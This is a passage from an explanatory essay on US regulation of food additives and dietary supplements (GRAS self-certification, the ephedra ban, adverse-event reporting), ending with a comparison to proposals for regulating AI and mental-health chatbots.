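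GRAS changed partly through drift, as new kinds of ingredients came under an old exemption, and partly because the FDA chose to replace a public review with an exchange of letters.

### Who decided that the ingredients were safe?

A company that decides its own ingredient is GRAS is certifying its own product, much like an AI developer judging its own model. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made the GRAS decision in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

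| Who decided | Notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the additive's manufacturer | 101 (22.4%) |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 (13.3%) |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultant chose | 290 (64.3%) |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 |

The panels had an average of 3.5 members, and 225 of the 290 included at least one of the same ten people. One emeritus professor who worked as a consultant sat on 128. Neltner and colleagues doubt that a shortage of experts explains the overlap, since one professional body alone had certified 1,200 food scientists.

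Neltner and colleagues did not assess the decisions themselves, so their study does not show that any were wrong. They acknowledge that people with a financial interest may still judge honestly. Three of the six authors worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was criticizing the exemption at the time. An industry critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* replied that the authors should have been pleased to find such a distinguished toxicologist on so many panels.

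That answers a doubt about the professor's competence, but the legal test is whether experts *generally* recognize a substance as safe. Three or four people the manufacturer chose, however distinguished, are weak evidence of what experts generally think. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) returned to the subject ten years later in *Out of balance* and found that the conflicts of interest persisted.

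These were also the cases that companies had chosen to show the FDA, and nobody has comparable data on the findings they did not share.

### Why nobody knows how far the exemption has spread

GAO found in 2010 that the FDA generally had no information about companies' GRAS findings unless the companies volunteered it. The agency had not told companies how to document their findings and did not check whether the findings were properly made. It had not systematically reconsidered the safety of existing GRAS substances since the 1980s. From 2004 through 2008, individuals and consumer groups filed 11 petitions about substances such as salt and trans fats, and the FDA had decided only one.

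Two of GAO's six recommendations are still open, including the most important one, that the FDA require basic information about every GRAS finding. GAO also asked the FDA to monitor companies' findings through random audits "or some other means". GAO closed that recommendation after the FDA took the much weaker step of issuing guidance on how to document the findings.

Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the FDA asked to see a GRAS finding that it had not received. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who drank caffeinated alcohol, the agency asked four manufacturers in writing whether they had found this use of caffeine to be GRAS, and none had. Outsiders cannot tell a company that skipped self-certification from one that did it carefully and told nobody.

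The number of unreported substances is therefore a guess. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the food industry, estimated about 1,000 in human food. In 2026 the FDA's economists took 1,000 as their minimum for human and animal food together, assumed a maximum of 3,000 and used the midpoint of 2,000. On that assumption, companies have notified the agency about roughly 40 percent of the substances they consider GRAS.

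The figures for flavorings are much better. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association runs a standing expert panel and keeps a public list of its decisions, so the FDA knows which substances the panel has evaluated. The list covers 3,016 substances. FDA regulations authorize 1,256 of these as flavors and prohibit 20, which leaves 1,740 on the market under the exemption. The industry is still judging its own products, and the FDA does not review the panel's decisions.

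The difference helps explain how an exemption can outgrow its purpose without anyone noticing. Congress wrote this one for familiar ingredients and did not require companies to report using it. The FDA would have gained nothing from a report that a pie contained cinnamon. Companies then applied the exemption to less familiar substances, one at a time and often with a plausible argument. Because they did not have to report these uses, the FDA had no rising count of them to prompt it to reconsider the exemption.

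### From food into supplements

Companies must notify the FDA of a new dietary ingredient (NDI) unless it is already in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form. Neltner and Maffini (2021) argue in *Broken GRAS* that some companies self-certify ingredients as GRAS to use this exception, and also to expand into ordinary food.

Suppose a company makes a new compound by fermentation and would rather not send a notice. It could proceed like this:

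1. It reviews the published studies, or pays a panel to do so, and concludes that the compound is GRAS in an energy drink. It does not have to tell the FDA.
2. It sells the energy drink.
3. It puts the same compound in a capsule and argues that no NDI notice is due, because the compound is already in the food supply.

The argument depends on the second step. Daniel Fabricant, then at the FDA, stressed in a webinar covered by NutraIngredients-USA's *‘Uptick’ in GRAS interest suggests industry looking for NDI alternative* that GRAS status alone did not exempt an ingredient from the notice, because people must already have used it in food. But the law does not specify how much use in food is enough or how long it must have lasted. Scott Bass, a lawyer who helped negotiate DSHEA, told Long (2021), in *‘GRAS loophole’ rears head in FDA supplements letter*, that the exception was for true foods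 and not for "something that was on the market for six months in a drink".

The FDA's drafts added to the uncertainty. Its 2011 draft guidance on the exception mentioned ingredients that companies had "self-affirmed" as GRAS, while the 2016 draft mentioned only those that the FDA had listed or affirmed. According to Natural Products Insider's *FDA official clarifies agency's position on NDI filing exemption*, the industry feared that the agency was trying to narrow the exception unlawfully, and Cara Welch of the FDA addressed the confusion at a workshop.

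A company that certifies an ingredient as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) formally faces a higher standard than one that files a new dietary ingredient (NDI) notice. A food ingredient must meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", while a new supplement ingredient need only be one that "will reasonably be expected to be safe". A company that conducted its GRAS review honestly may therefore have better evidence than an NDI notice would require, but the FDA does not see that evidence.

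Long's article describes how this affected enforcement. Natural Alternatives International, which sells the amino acid beta-alanine, asked the FDA to act against generic versions for which nobody had filed an NDI notice. Welch declined in April 2021 because the FDA had evidence that beta-alanine was present in energy drinks and would have to prove that the exception to the notice requirement did not apply. Robert Durkin, a former FDA official whose law firm represented the company, called this a weak reason, since the agency has to settle such questions before any enforcement action. Marc Ullman, another industry lawyer, said the FDA could instead have required importers to demonstrate compliance at the border. If Ullman is right, the exception made enforcement harder but does not fully explain why the FDA did not act.

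Lawyers in the industry disagree about the quality of the private reviews. Bass told Long that the majority were "garbage". Ashish Talati, who had worked on more than 100 GRAS projects, called them "very well done" and predicted that the FDA would not object to them. Both views are hard to test while the reviews stay private. The FDA's low rejection rate for the notices it receives does not show who is right, since companies are more likely to volunteer their strongest cases.

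### What 1,200 notices can and cannot show

By 2021 the FDA had received about 1,200 NDI notices in 27 years. Over roughly the same period, the number of supplements on sale grew from about 4,000 to about 80,000, or considerably more by some counts. That is about one notice for every 63 additional products, but the ratio alone doesn't show that companies have ignored the requirement on a vast scale.

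The comparison suggests that some companies don't file required notices, but it can't show how many, because notices are required for ingredients rather than products. Thousands of the additional products could be new brands of vitamin D or new mixtures of old herbs, none of which needs a notice. One supplier's notice can cover an ingredient that dozens of brands use. Other new ingredients qualify for the exception because people already eat them. The number of notices can also overstate compliance, because several companies may file notices for the same ingredient and the FDA may find a notice inadequate.

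Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many ingredients introduced since October 1994 needed a notice. A total of 1,200 notices would suggest fairly good compliance if 1,500 ingredients needed one, but if 6,000 did, companies would have failed to report most of them. The growth in products is consistent with either number. There is also no authoritative list of the ingredients on sale in 1994, so even which ingredients count as new is open to dispute.

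Still, other evidence suggests that the requirement has not worked as Congress intended. Bass assumed that most new ingredients would go through FDA review. Stuart Pape, another lawyer Long interviewed, called the provision "a big disappointment" for anyone who had hoped it would show the FDA what was entering the market.

### The state of reform in December 2026

In August 2026, the FDA proposed requiring a notice for most substances that companies consider GRAS. Henderson (2026) explains in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* that this would not be pre-market approval, because a company could still sell a substance before sending the notice or while the FDA was evaluating it. Exceptions would include uses that the agency has already listed or has said it has no questions about.

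For substances already on the market, companies could send a shorter submission with the substance's identity, uses and levels of use, and evidence that it was already on sale. They would have one year to submit it, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The FDA would publish the information without endorsing the company's conclusion, and could demand a full notice later.

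Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports told Henderson's magazine that the proposal lacked real enforcement and would not apply to chemicals already in food. The complaint about existing chemicals seems overstated, since the shorter submissions are meant for them, but the complaint about enforcement has some merit. Gibson Dunn notes that if a company failed to notify the FDA, the agency would treat this as one factor in deciding which substances to review first. That is a mild consequence, and it depends on the FDA finding out about the substance some other way.

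The industry's objections concern the FDA's authority and capacity. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* expects a significant legal challenge, in which opponents could point to the FDA's 2016 decision to leave notice voluntary. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) also questions whether the FDA can administer the program. A trade association quoted by Nutritional Outlook (2026) asked whether the deadlines were realistic, whether conflicting state rules might follow and whether a backlog of notices would delay products.

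The FDA estimates the total cost at about $10.5 million a year over ten years, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. That is little for the whole food industry, but the estimated cost to each small business is between $7,800 and $53,100. The agency lacked the data to estimate the benefits, which would depend on substances it does not yet know about.

The public can comment until December 9, 2026. Companies would have to comply 18 months after a final rule took effect, so even a very quick decision would not bind them before the second half of 2028. The proposal would keep the exception for supplement ingredients. But the company with the fermented compound would have to tell the FDA about its energy drink, so the agency would at least know the compound existed.

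In October 2026, the FDA finalized its guidance on the identity and safety of new supplement ingredients, fifteen years after the first draft. Daniells reports that it allows more flexible, case-by-case assessments, accepts alternative testing methods and suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a history of safe use. The industry welcomed the flexibility but doubted that some of the recommendations were practical. Other sections of the guidance are still to come. Clearer instructions may encourage companies that already intend to file a notice, but they do little about companies that believe they are exempt from filing.

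N-acetyl-L-cysteine (NAC) presents the opposite problem, a popular supplement that the law excludes. Although people had been buying NAC as a supplement for decades, the FDA confirmed in March 2022 that products containing it could not be dietary supplements, because the law bars selling a substance as a supplement if it was a drug first. That August the agency announced that it would generally not enforce the exclusion, and on November 16, 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to lift it, after a review that identified no safety concerns.

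The agency has had the power to make such exceptions since 1994, and this is the first time it has used it. Sellers have little reason to object, since the rule would make their products lawful. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and the policy of not enforcing the exclusion continues in the meantime. A legal threshold can go out of date by covering too much as well as too little, and the FDA took more than four years after stating this problem to propose a fix.

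The dispute over whether companies should have to list their supplements with the FDA predates the 2026 bills. In 2022, a Senate package of FDA legislation included a listing requirement, but Congress dropped the requirement before passing the final law. The Natural Products Association has opposed listing, arguing that only law-abiding companies would comply.

Even a list of lawful products would be useful alongside GRAS reform. The FDA would learn about ingredients from mandatory GRAS notices and could use the list to see which supplements contained them. It could also look for supplement ingredients that no company had notified it about, and ask why. Congress has not passed either of the 2026 bills, and both will lapse if it doesn't do so before the new Congress begins in early January 2027.

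## How long does it take to get a dangerous supplement off the market?

The FDA took almost ten years to get the stimulant herb ephedra off the market. It warned doctors about ephedra in September 1994, the month before DSHEA became law, and its ban took effect in April 2004. Chinese physicians had traditionally used ephedra for asthma and hay fever, but American companies sold it for weight loss and energy, often mixed with caffeine. Its active ingredients, called ephedrine alkaloids, raise blood pressure and speed up the heart.

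The FDA suspected early on that ephedra was dangerous. It spent most of the decade looking for evidence that auditors and courts would accept, while Americans took as many as 2 billion doses a year, by the industry's estimate.

### A dose limit that the FDA could not defend

The first evidence against ephedra came from patients, relatives and doctors who chose to report injuries. In February 1995 the FDA warned consumers about Nature's Formula One, which contained ephedra. That October it brought together pharmacologists, physicians and industry representatives, who could not agree on what to do. In August 1996 more than half the members of its Food Advisory Committee concluded that no safe dose could be identified and recommended taking ephedra products off the market. Most of the others thought a fairly low dose would be reasonably safe.

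The FDA chose the milder course and in June 1997 proposed banning supplements that supplied at least 8 milligrams of ephedrine alkaloids per serving or 24 milligrams per day. The rule would also have required labels with instructions to stop use after seven days, and barred companies from combining ephedra with other stimulants such as caffeine.

To defend the limit, the FDA had to show that supplements presented a significant or unreasonable risk at doses as low as 8 milligrams. Clinical trials had found side effects at 20 milligrams per dose but gave no information about lower doses. GAO reported in July 1999 that the agency had instead used more than 800 injury reports, from which it obtained and tested 34 product samples. Thirteen gave valid results and contained less than 20 milligrams. The FDA saw a pattern of harm at around 10 milligrams and lowered the figure to 8 to allow for variation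 in the plants and the tests.

The limit therefore depended entirely on 13 poor reports. In three, a physician had stated that the supplement was not the cause. Three people had had similar problems before taking the product or well after stopping. The FDA obtained one product sample two years after the injury, by which time the maker might have changed the recipe. GAO also reviewed a random 92 of all 864 reports and found that 39 percent did not give the amount taken and 62 percent included no medical records. The FDA had acknowledged that anywhere from 10 to 73 percent of the reports might have nothing to do with ephedra.

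The evidence for the seven-day limit was no stronger, since it came from studies of people who had taken stimulants for months or years. Pharmacies were also selling asthma medicines with 12.5 to 25 milligrams of synthetic ephedrine per dose, and thousands of people wrote to the FDA asking it not to treat supplements more strictly than those drugs.

GAO thought the reports justified considering some action and did not conclude that ephedra was safe, but it recommended that the FDA find better support for its limits. The FDA withdrew the limits in April 2000. Only days earlier, according to GAO's later testimony to Congress, *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse, 2003), the FDA had concluded that ephedra supplements posed a "significant public health hazard". The two decisions can be consistent, because evidence that a substance is hazardous may still be far too weak to show where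 a numerical limit belongs.

For a time, the lighter rules for supplements allowed a mixture that the stricter rules for drugs did not. In September 2001 the FDA barred over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with another stimulant. Companies could still sell supplements that combined ephedra with caffeine, because the FDA had not finished that part of its 1997 proposal.

### The complaints that Metabolife kept

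More evidence existed, but the FDA did not have it. Metabolife International, the largest maker of ephedra supplements, ran a telephone line on which nurses answered customers' health questions. In April 1998 its president, Michael Ellis, told the FDA that no customer had ever notified the company of a serious health problem caused by its main product, Metabolife 356. The company's lawyer repeated this in February 1999. By then Metabolife had received at least 138 reports of significant problems, including heart attacks, strokes and seizures, according to *Adverse Event Reports from Metabolife* (2002), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform.

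Metabolife released its records in August 2002, after newspapers reported that the Justice Department was investigating its statements. Lester Crawford, then the FDA's deputy commissioner, said the company had "refused and resisted us at every step of the way" (News On 6, *Government seeks criminal investigation of seller of ephedra dietary supplement*). In written answers to a Senate committee, Metabolife said that a confidentiality order in a private lawsuit had covered the records, and that it considered the FDA's attempts to get them through that lawsuit inappropriate.

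Keeping the complaints private was legal because supplement makers had no duty to report injuries to the FDA. Makers of new drugs did, and so did makers of infant formula, which, like supplements, needs no pre-market approval. Ellis pleaded guilty to making false statements to the FDA about the complaints, and in June 2008 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California (2008) announced a sentence of six months in custody and a $20,000 fine.

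GAO reviewed the files in 2003 and found 14,684 call records that mentioned at least one health problem, including 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths. Several other reviewers, including Metabolife, got broadly similar totals for the most serious events but disagreed about what the reports meant. Metabolife's paid consultants saw no evidence of danger, while the House staff emphasized that many callers were young and had followed the directions on the label.

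The records were too incomplete to settle the question. In some, the only evidence was a single word such as "seizure". Most omitted the caller's age or sex, and the company had not systematically followed up. Among the serious cases that noted the amount taken, 97 percent of callers said they had stayed within the recommended dose. This is some evidence that overdoses were not the cause, although callers may not have admitted to taking too much.

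The files do give a rough idea of how little information the FDA had. By September 2002 it had received 322 reports about Metabolife 356 from all sources, about one for every 45 call records the company held. Many of the calls concerned minor complaints, but with even a list of those, the agency would have known which customers to contact while they could still remember what they had taken.

### Better evidence and a different argument

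In early 2003, a RAND Corporation team working for the National Institutes of Health reviewed the trials and injury reports together. *Efficacy and Safety of Ephedra and Ephedrine for Weight Loss*, by Shekelle, Hardy and colleagues, found modest short-term weight loss and a two- to threefold increase in the risk of palpitations, stomach upsets and psychiatric symptoms. According to Wellbery's summary, *Safety and Efficacy of Ephedra for Weight Loss*, the review could not rule out more serious harms, but if they occurred they were uncommon.

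Trials are bad at detecting uncommon harms. If 1,000 people take a product in trials and none has a stroke, the true risk over the same period could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. Among a million users, that would mean up to about 3,000 strokes.

The RAND team therefore also looked for individual cases with few other explanations. It called a case a "sentinel event" if records documented the injury, the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine within the previous 24 hours, and investigators had excluded other causes with reasonable certainty. It found 21, including strokes, heart attacks and deaths. The team thought these cases justified further research into whether ephedra caused such events, but did not conclude that it did.

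Another study that spring, *The Relative Safety of Ephedra Compared with Other Herbal Products* (Bent et al., 2003), calculated that ephedra products made up 0.82 percent of herbal product sales in the United States but 64 percent of the adverse reactions to herbs reported to poison control centers in 2001. The comparison is imperfect because sales are a crude measure of how many people take a product, and bad publicity encourages people to report reactions. But even if ephedra's real share of sales had been ten times higher, its share of reactions would still have been almost eight times its share of sales.

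By this time the market was shrinking even without an FDA ban. Illinois banned ephedra in 2003, the retailer General Nutrition Centers stopped selling it, and some manufacturers dropped it. On December 30 the FDA announced a coming ban and wrote to more than 60 companies, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Bans Sale of Ephedra* (2004). The FDA published the rule in February 2004, and it took effect on April 12.

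The FDA had better evidence than in 1997, but it had also changed what it was trying to prove. Its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) argued that ephedra's risks outweighed its benefits at any dose. A complete ban was a much bigger step than an 8-milligram limit, but it was easier to justify because the FDA no longer had to explain why 8 milligrams was dangerous and 7 was not.

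### What makes a risk unreasonable?

DSHEA's test is whether a supplement poses a "significant or unreasonable" risk, and the ephedra rule relied only on "unreasonable". The FDA considered a risk unreasonable if it outweighed the product's known and reasonably likely benefits, given the claims and directions on the label. On this reading, a small chance of a stroke might be acceptable in a product that prevented heart disease but not in one that helped people lose a few pounds for a few months.

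The FDA also argued that it needed only scientific evidence of a risk, not proof that a product had injured a particular person. A few isolated injury reports might not meet that standard, but reports could count when they agreed with what scientists already knew about a substance. For ephedra, the agency combined the reports with published studies and the well-established effects of similar stimulants.

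Nutraceutical Corporation, which sold ephedra with a recommended dose of 10 milligrams a day or less, challenged the ban. In 2005 a federal district court in Utah ruled for the company. It held that the Act did not call for weighing risks against benefits, and that doing so in effect made companies prove that their products worked. It also held that the FDA needed evidence about low doses in particular, and that the agency's failure to find a safe dose did not show that 10 milligrams was unsafe.

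A federal appeals court reversed this decision in August 2006. The Department of Justice's brief defending the result, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*, sets out the court's reasoning. The court thought "unreasonable" necessarily involved comparing risks with benefits. It found that the burden of proof had not shifted, because the FDA had gathered the evidence on both sides itself and still had to show that the risks outweighed the benefits.

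The low-dose evidence was the weakest part of the FDA's case. Nobody had run trials of ephedra supplements at 10 milligrams a day. Mario Inchiosa, a pharmacologist, estimated the effect of a comparable dose of ephedrine from published data on small infusions of epinephrine (adrenaline), adjusting for epinephrine's greater potency. He concluded that 9 milligrams a day might be dangerous. The district court had dismissed this as "a hypothetical mathematical model". The appeals court accepted it because Inchiosa had used peer-reviewed data and ordinary pharmacology, and had allowed generously for error.

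A calculation about one substance is arguably thin evidence for banning another, but the law had helped create the lack of better evidence. Companies had not been required to test ephedra on people, so there were few good trials, and by the time the FDA wanted one, it considered running one unethical. If the district court's view had prevailed, a company could have benefited from never having studied its own product.

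The industry's deeper objection was that weighing benefits indirectly subjects supplements to drug regulation. Nutraceutical's lawyer, Jonathan Emord, said in Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007) that this method belonged mainly to drugs and could invite challenges to future FDA actions. The objection has some merit, because once a safety question comes up, a product with no proven benefit has nothing to offset even a small risk. Ephedrine stayed legal in asthma drugs at higher doses than in Nutraceutical's supplements because those drugs had a recognized benefit and carried detailed warnings.

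Making a general rule also got the FDA more deference in court than suing one seller would have. Under DSHEA, courts must decide safety cases without deferring to the FDA, but two appeals courts held that this does not apply when a company challenges a regulation. The judges in Utah's appeals circuit thought the weight of the evidence supported the ban even without that deference.

In March 2007 the Utah court rejected a remaining claim, that the FDA had given the public too little notice of its risk-benefit test (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*; Cassell, 2007). In May the Supreme Court declined to hear the main case. The ban was the FDA's first on a supplement, and the record behind it ran to 133,000 pages.

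### Why so few injuries reach the FDA

Between February 1993 and July 2003 the FDA received 2,277 reports about ephedra supplements, 15 times as many as it received about St. John's wort, the next most reported herb. In 2001 the health department's Inspector General cited an FDA-commissioned study estimating that the agency heard about less than 1 percent of the harmful events linked to supplements.

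The estimate is a reason to treat a short list of reports as weak evidence of safety. It doesn't justify multiplying 2,277 by a hundred, because it covers all supplements and all kinds of events. People are more likely to report a heart attack than a headache, and more likely to suspect a product that has been in the news.

Congress responded in December 2006 with a law that Senator Hatch, DSHEA's chief sponsor, also sponsored. Since December 2007, the company named on a supplement's label has had to forward reports of serious adverse events to the FDA within 15 business days of receiving them. Such events include deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, lasting disabilities, birth defects, and cases that need treatment to prevent one of these.

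The law would have required Metabolife to pass on its reports of heart attacks and strokes. Most of its other call records would probably have stayed private, because ordinary palpitations or a rise in blood pressure do not necessarily meet the definition of a serious adverse event. The law also does not help when an injured person never contacts the company, or when a seller of capsules with hidden drugs does not intend to report injuries.

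Reporting did improve. GAO found in 2009 that the FDA had received 948 reports about supplements in the first ten months of 2008, up from 298 in the same months of 2007. Companies had sent 596 of the 948 because the law now required them to. But the FDA estimated at the time that about 50,000 supplement-related adverse events occurred each year, including mild ones. In 2013 GAO counted 6,307 reports for 2008 through 2011 and noted that poison control centers were still receiving more reports than the FDA.

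Poison center figures also need careful reading because they can include cases in which nobody was harmed. Traver cites 274,998 supplement "exposures" reported to the centers from 2000 through 2012 as a sign of how common bad outcomes are, but an exposure is any case in which somebody took or touched a product. A parent may call about a child who turns out to be fine.

Hospital records avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on anyone deciding to file a report. Geller and colleagues (2015, *New England Journal of Medicine*) used records from 63 emergency departments chosen to represent the country. From 3,667 cases between 2004 and 2013, they estimated that supplements sent about 23,000 people to emergency departments each year (likely range roughly 18,600 to 27,400), and that about 2,150 of them were hospitalized.

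| Group | What brought them to the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Young children | Swallowing supplements while unsupervised accounted for about a fifth of all visits |
| Young adults | Weight-loss and energy products often caused palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart |
| People 65 and over | Choking or trouble swallowing a pill accounted for more than a third of visits, mostly with vitamins and minerals |

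These figures support part of the industry's defense. Safer packaging and smaller pills would do more than pre-market review of new ingredients to help a child who swallows a bottle of iron tablets or an older woman who chokes on a calcium pill, because neither injury involves a hidden drug or a novel stimulant. Supplements also caused less than 5 percent as many emergency visits as medicines did, although medicines have larger benefits.

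But excluding unsupervised children, weight-loss products accounted for about a quarter of the visits that involved a single supplement, and energy products for another tenth. Both are among the categories in which laboratories keep finding undeclared drugs and the stimulants that replaced ephedra. Geller's team relied on doctors' notes and did not test the products, so nobody knows how many of those patients had taken an ingredient missing from the label.

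### Can the FDA act faster now?

A 2011 food safety law, passed after the ephedra case, gave the FDA the power to order a recall if a food or supplement is probably adulterated and is likely to cause serious harm or death. The agency must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. The threat of an order can be enough to get a product withdrawn. In September 2013, doctors in Hawaii reported a cluster of severe hepatitis among people who had taken OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement. The FDA objected that the product contained aegeline, a new ingredient for which no company had filed a safety notice. In early November, the agency told the maker, USPlabs, that it could order a recall, and the company withdrew the product within days.

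Getting aegeline off the market took about two months, compared with almost ten years for ephedra. The FDA's new recall power helped, but so did the type of ingredient. Ephedra had been on sale before 1994, whereas aegeline was new, so the FDA could rely on the lack of evidence that it was safe. The FDA did not order a food or supplement recall until April 2018, when a company refused to withdraw kratom products contaminated with salmonella.

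Inspections are a more limited tool. Crosse reported that from 1999 to 2003 the FDA and its state partners inspected about 6 percent of known supplement factories a year, or about one visit per factory every 17 years. Inspectors visited 800 facilities in fiscal 2025. But they check whether a factory is clean and its products match their labels, so a well-run factory could have passed while making ephedra capsules, as long as each contained the stated dose.

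Shortages of staff and money limit all of this work. Traver calls the FDA severely underfunded. In March 2025, its parent department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it said inspectors would not be affected. Investigating an injury report means finding the patient, obtaining medical records and often testing what is left in the bottle, so an agency with too few people can receive more reports without learning much more from them.

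The kind of harm also affects how long removal takes. In Hawaii, doctors saw several cases of a rare illness in a small population, and the patients had taken the same product. Ephedra was suspected of causing heart attacks and strokes, which have many other causes and which doctors all over the country treat every day. A recall power is useful once the FDA knows which product to recall, but it would have done little to shorten the years in which the agency could not show whether ephedra was responsible.

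## Can the supplement record tell us anything about AI?

Most people who compare AI with FDA-regulated products mean drugs, not supplements. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. The White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had already ruled out formal licensing in July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that the industry and the administration could instead agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

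The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) includes a passage in which Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell call for an AI regulator with "distinct trigger points" for deciding how closely to review an algorithm, much as the FDA has more power over drugs than over supplements. They present the distinction between drugs and supplements as a sensible way to save effort, but the record on supplements suggests that lighter oversight has had drawbacks.

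### The comparison with drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's drug regulation, has compared AI oversight with that system in two papers. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) set out a preliminary version of the comparison, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024) developed it. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This works for drugs because the FDA can identify the molecule and its maker, can see that trials are taking place, and mostly knows which harms to look for.

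AI meets these conditions less well. A developer or customer can change a model after its release, and it's unclear how much change makes it a new product. If the law defines the product too widely, reviewers may miss a dangerous model because they have so many to examine, but if the definition is too narrow, they may never get to review that model.

The harms are also hard to count. Carpenter borrows a simple model from insurance:

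total harm = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ

Here n is the number of harmful events in some period, and each Y is the cost of one event. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, at an average cost of $50,000. A regulator can expect about 1,000 cases and $50 million of harm among a million patients. Nobody has reliable figures for how often an AI model might help someone release a pathogen, or for how much each release would cost.

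This is a good argument against copying drug approval, but not against oversight. Carpenter and Ezell think the missing conditions could develop, and that regulators could learn what works from lighter rules. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to act after sale, and approval before sale came only in 1938. Carpenter suggests that regulators could use even a simple register of AI models to learn how much useful evidence a minimal disclosure rule produces and how often developers evade it. Supplements are a discouraging example, because their lighter rules have lasted 32 years without a product register, so the FDA has learned much less from them than it could have. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning gradually is risky if the worst harms come early and are hard to undo.

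Two research institutes disagree about where an approval requirement would belong. The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but it thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list those models' possible harms in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on 20 expert interviews and a literature review, recommends approval for the general models themselves. It finds them at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel.

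The AI Now Institute's approach seems better for ordinary failures, such as a hiring tool that rejects good candidates, because a tester can check how well the tool does its job. It does less to address a dangerous ability that people can use without any special application. But approving general models could be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and that similar costs in AI could favor the largest companies. It also warns that the FDA assesses a fairly narrow range of risks and relies on industry for expertise.

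The institute's report describes how some medical devices, like supplements, have drifted away from what regulators had in mind. A company can get the FDA to clear some devices by showing that they resemble an earlier one. After several rounds of this, the newest device may be far from the use that the FDA originally reviewed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but in July 2026 it argued that the White House had created something worse, a disguised licensing system with no public standard for what made a model too dangerous. An executive order had set up supposedly voluntary testing of frontier models. When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government imposed export controls, and the company shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute said the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific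 risks rather than on computing power. The objection to vague standards is fair whatever one thinks of licensing, since a developer can't plan for a threshold that nobody has published.

### Chatbots as supplements

*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) takes the supplement comparison further, but only for chatbots that people use for mental well-being. US law already divides these tools into two tiers. Software intended to diagnose or treat mental illness is a medical device, which the FDA regulates strictly. Tools for general well-being are consumer technology, which the Federal Trade Commission regulates fairly lightly. As with supplements, a product's tier depends more on its intended use than on what it can do.

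Companies in the stricter tier can find it hard to compete. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that had operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval. It did so partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because it faced competition from newer chatbots that did not seek approval.

Cooper and colleagues first interviewed 18 experts in technology, ethics and policy. The experts agreed on little, and some in health policy were unsure why they had been asked to take part. But all responded to the idea that some chatbots resemble supplements and others over-the-counter drugs. The team then studied more than 100 US policy documents, added two comparisons with services, and discussed the results with some of the original experts and six new ones.

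| | Guarantees a specific benefit | Promises general improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Over-the-counter drug: a therapy chatbot that has passed clinical trials | Supplement: a chatbot that offers a proven therapy but does not guarantee to deliver it effectively |
| Service | Primary care: a chatbot that guarantees effective therapy or a referral | Yoga instructor: a journaling tool that guides reflection |

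The categories overlap. Cooper and colleagues also use yoga instructors as a comparison for chatbots that offer proven therapies without guaranteeing results. Still, the table helps separate risks. For drug-like chatbots, the experts worried most about safety, effectiveness and equal access. For supplement-like ones, they worried more that people would use a chatbot in place of treatment or friends.

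The experts disagreed about whether large benefits for many users could justify severe harm to a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology said yes. A psychiatric nurse practitioner cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Experts from ethics and design mostly had strong reservations, and one cited the suicide of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot.

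They also disagreed about whether a supplement-like chatbot is a responsible product. Some saw nothing wrong with an ineffective tool as long as it harmed nobody and did not replace treatment. Others thought that its limited usefulness was enough to disqualify it, or that something was bound to go wrong under such light regulation. An FDA committee on AI mental-health tools took up the same question when it discussed which products need authorization at all, according to the National Law Review.

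The study helps sort out what a chatbot's maker owes its users, but it has little information on how lighter tiers of regulation work in practice. Its experts broadly agreed that supplements have few benefits and few safety risks, which describes vitamin tablets better than weight-loss capsules with hidden drugs. The FDA does not require supplements to contain proven active ingredients, though Cooper and colleagues write as if it did. Some products lack even the ingredients on their labels.

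### How AI differs from supplements

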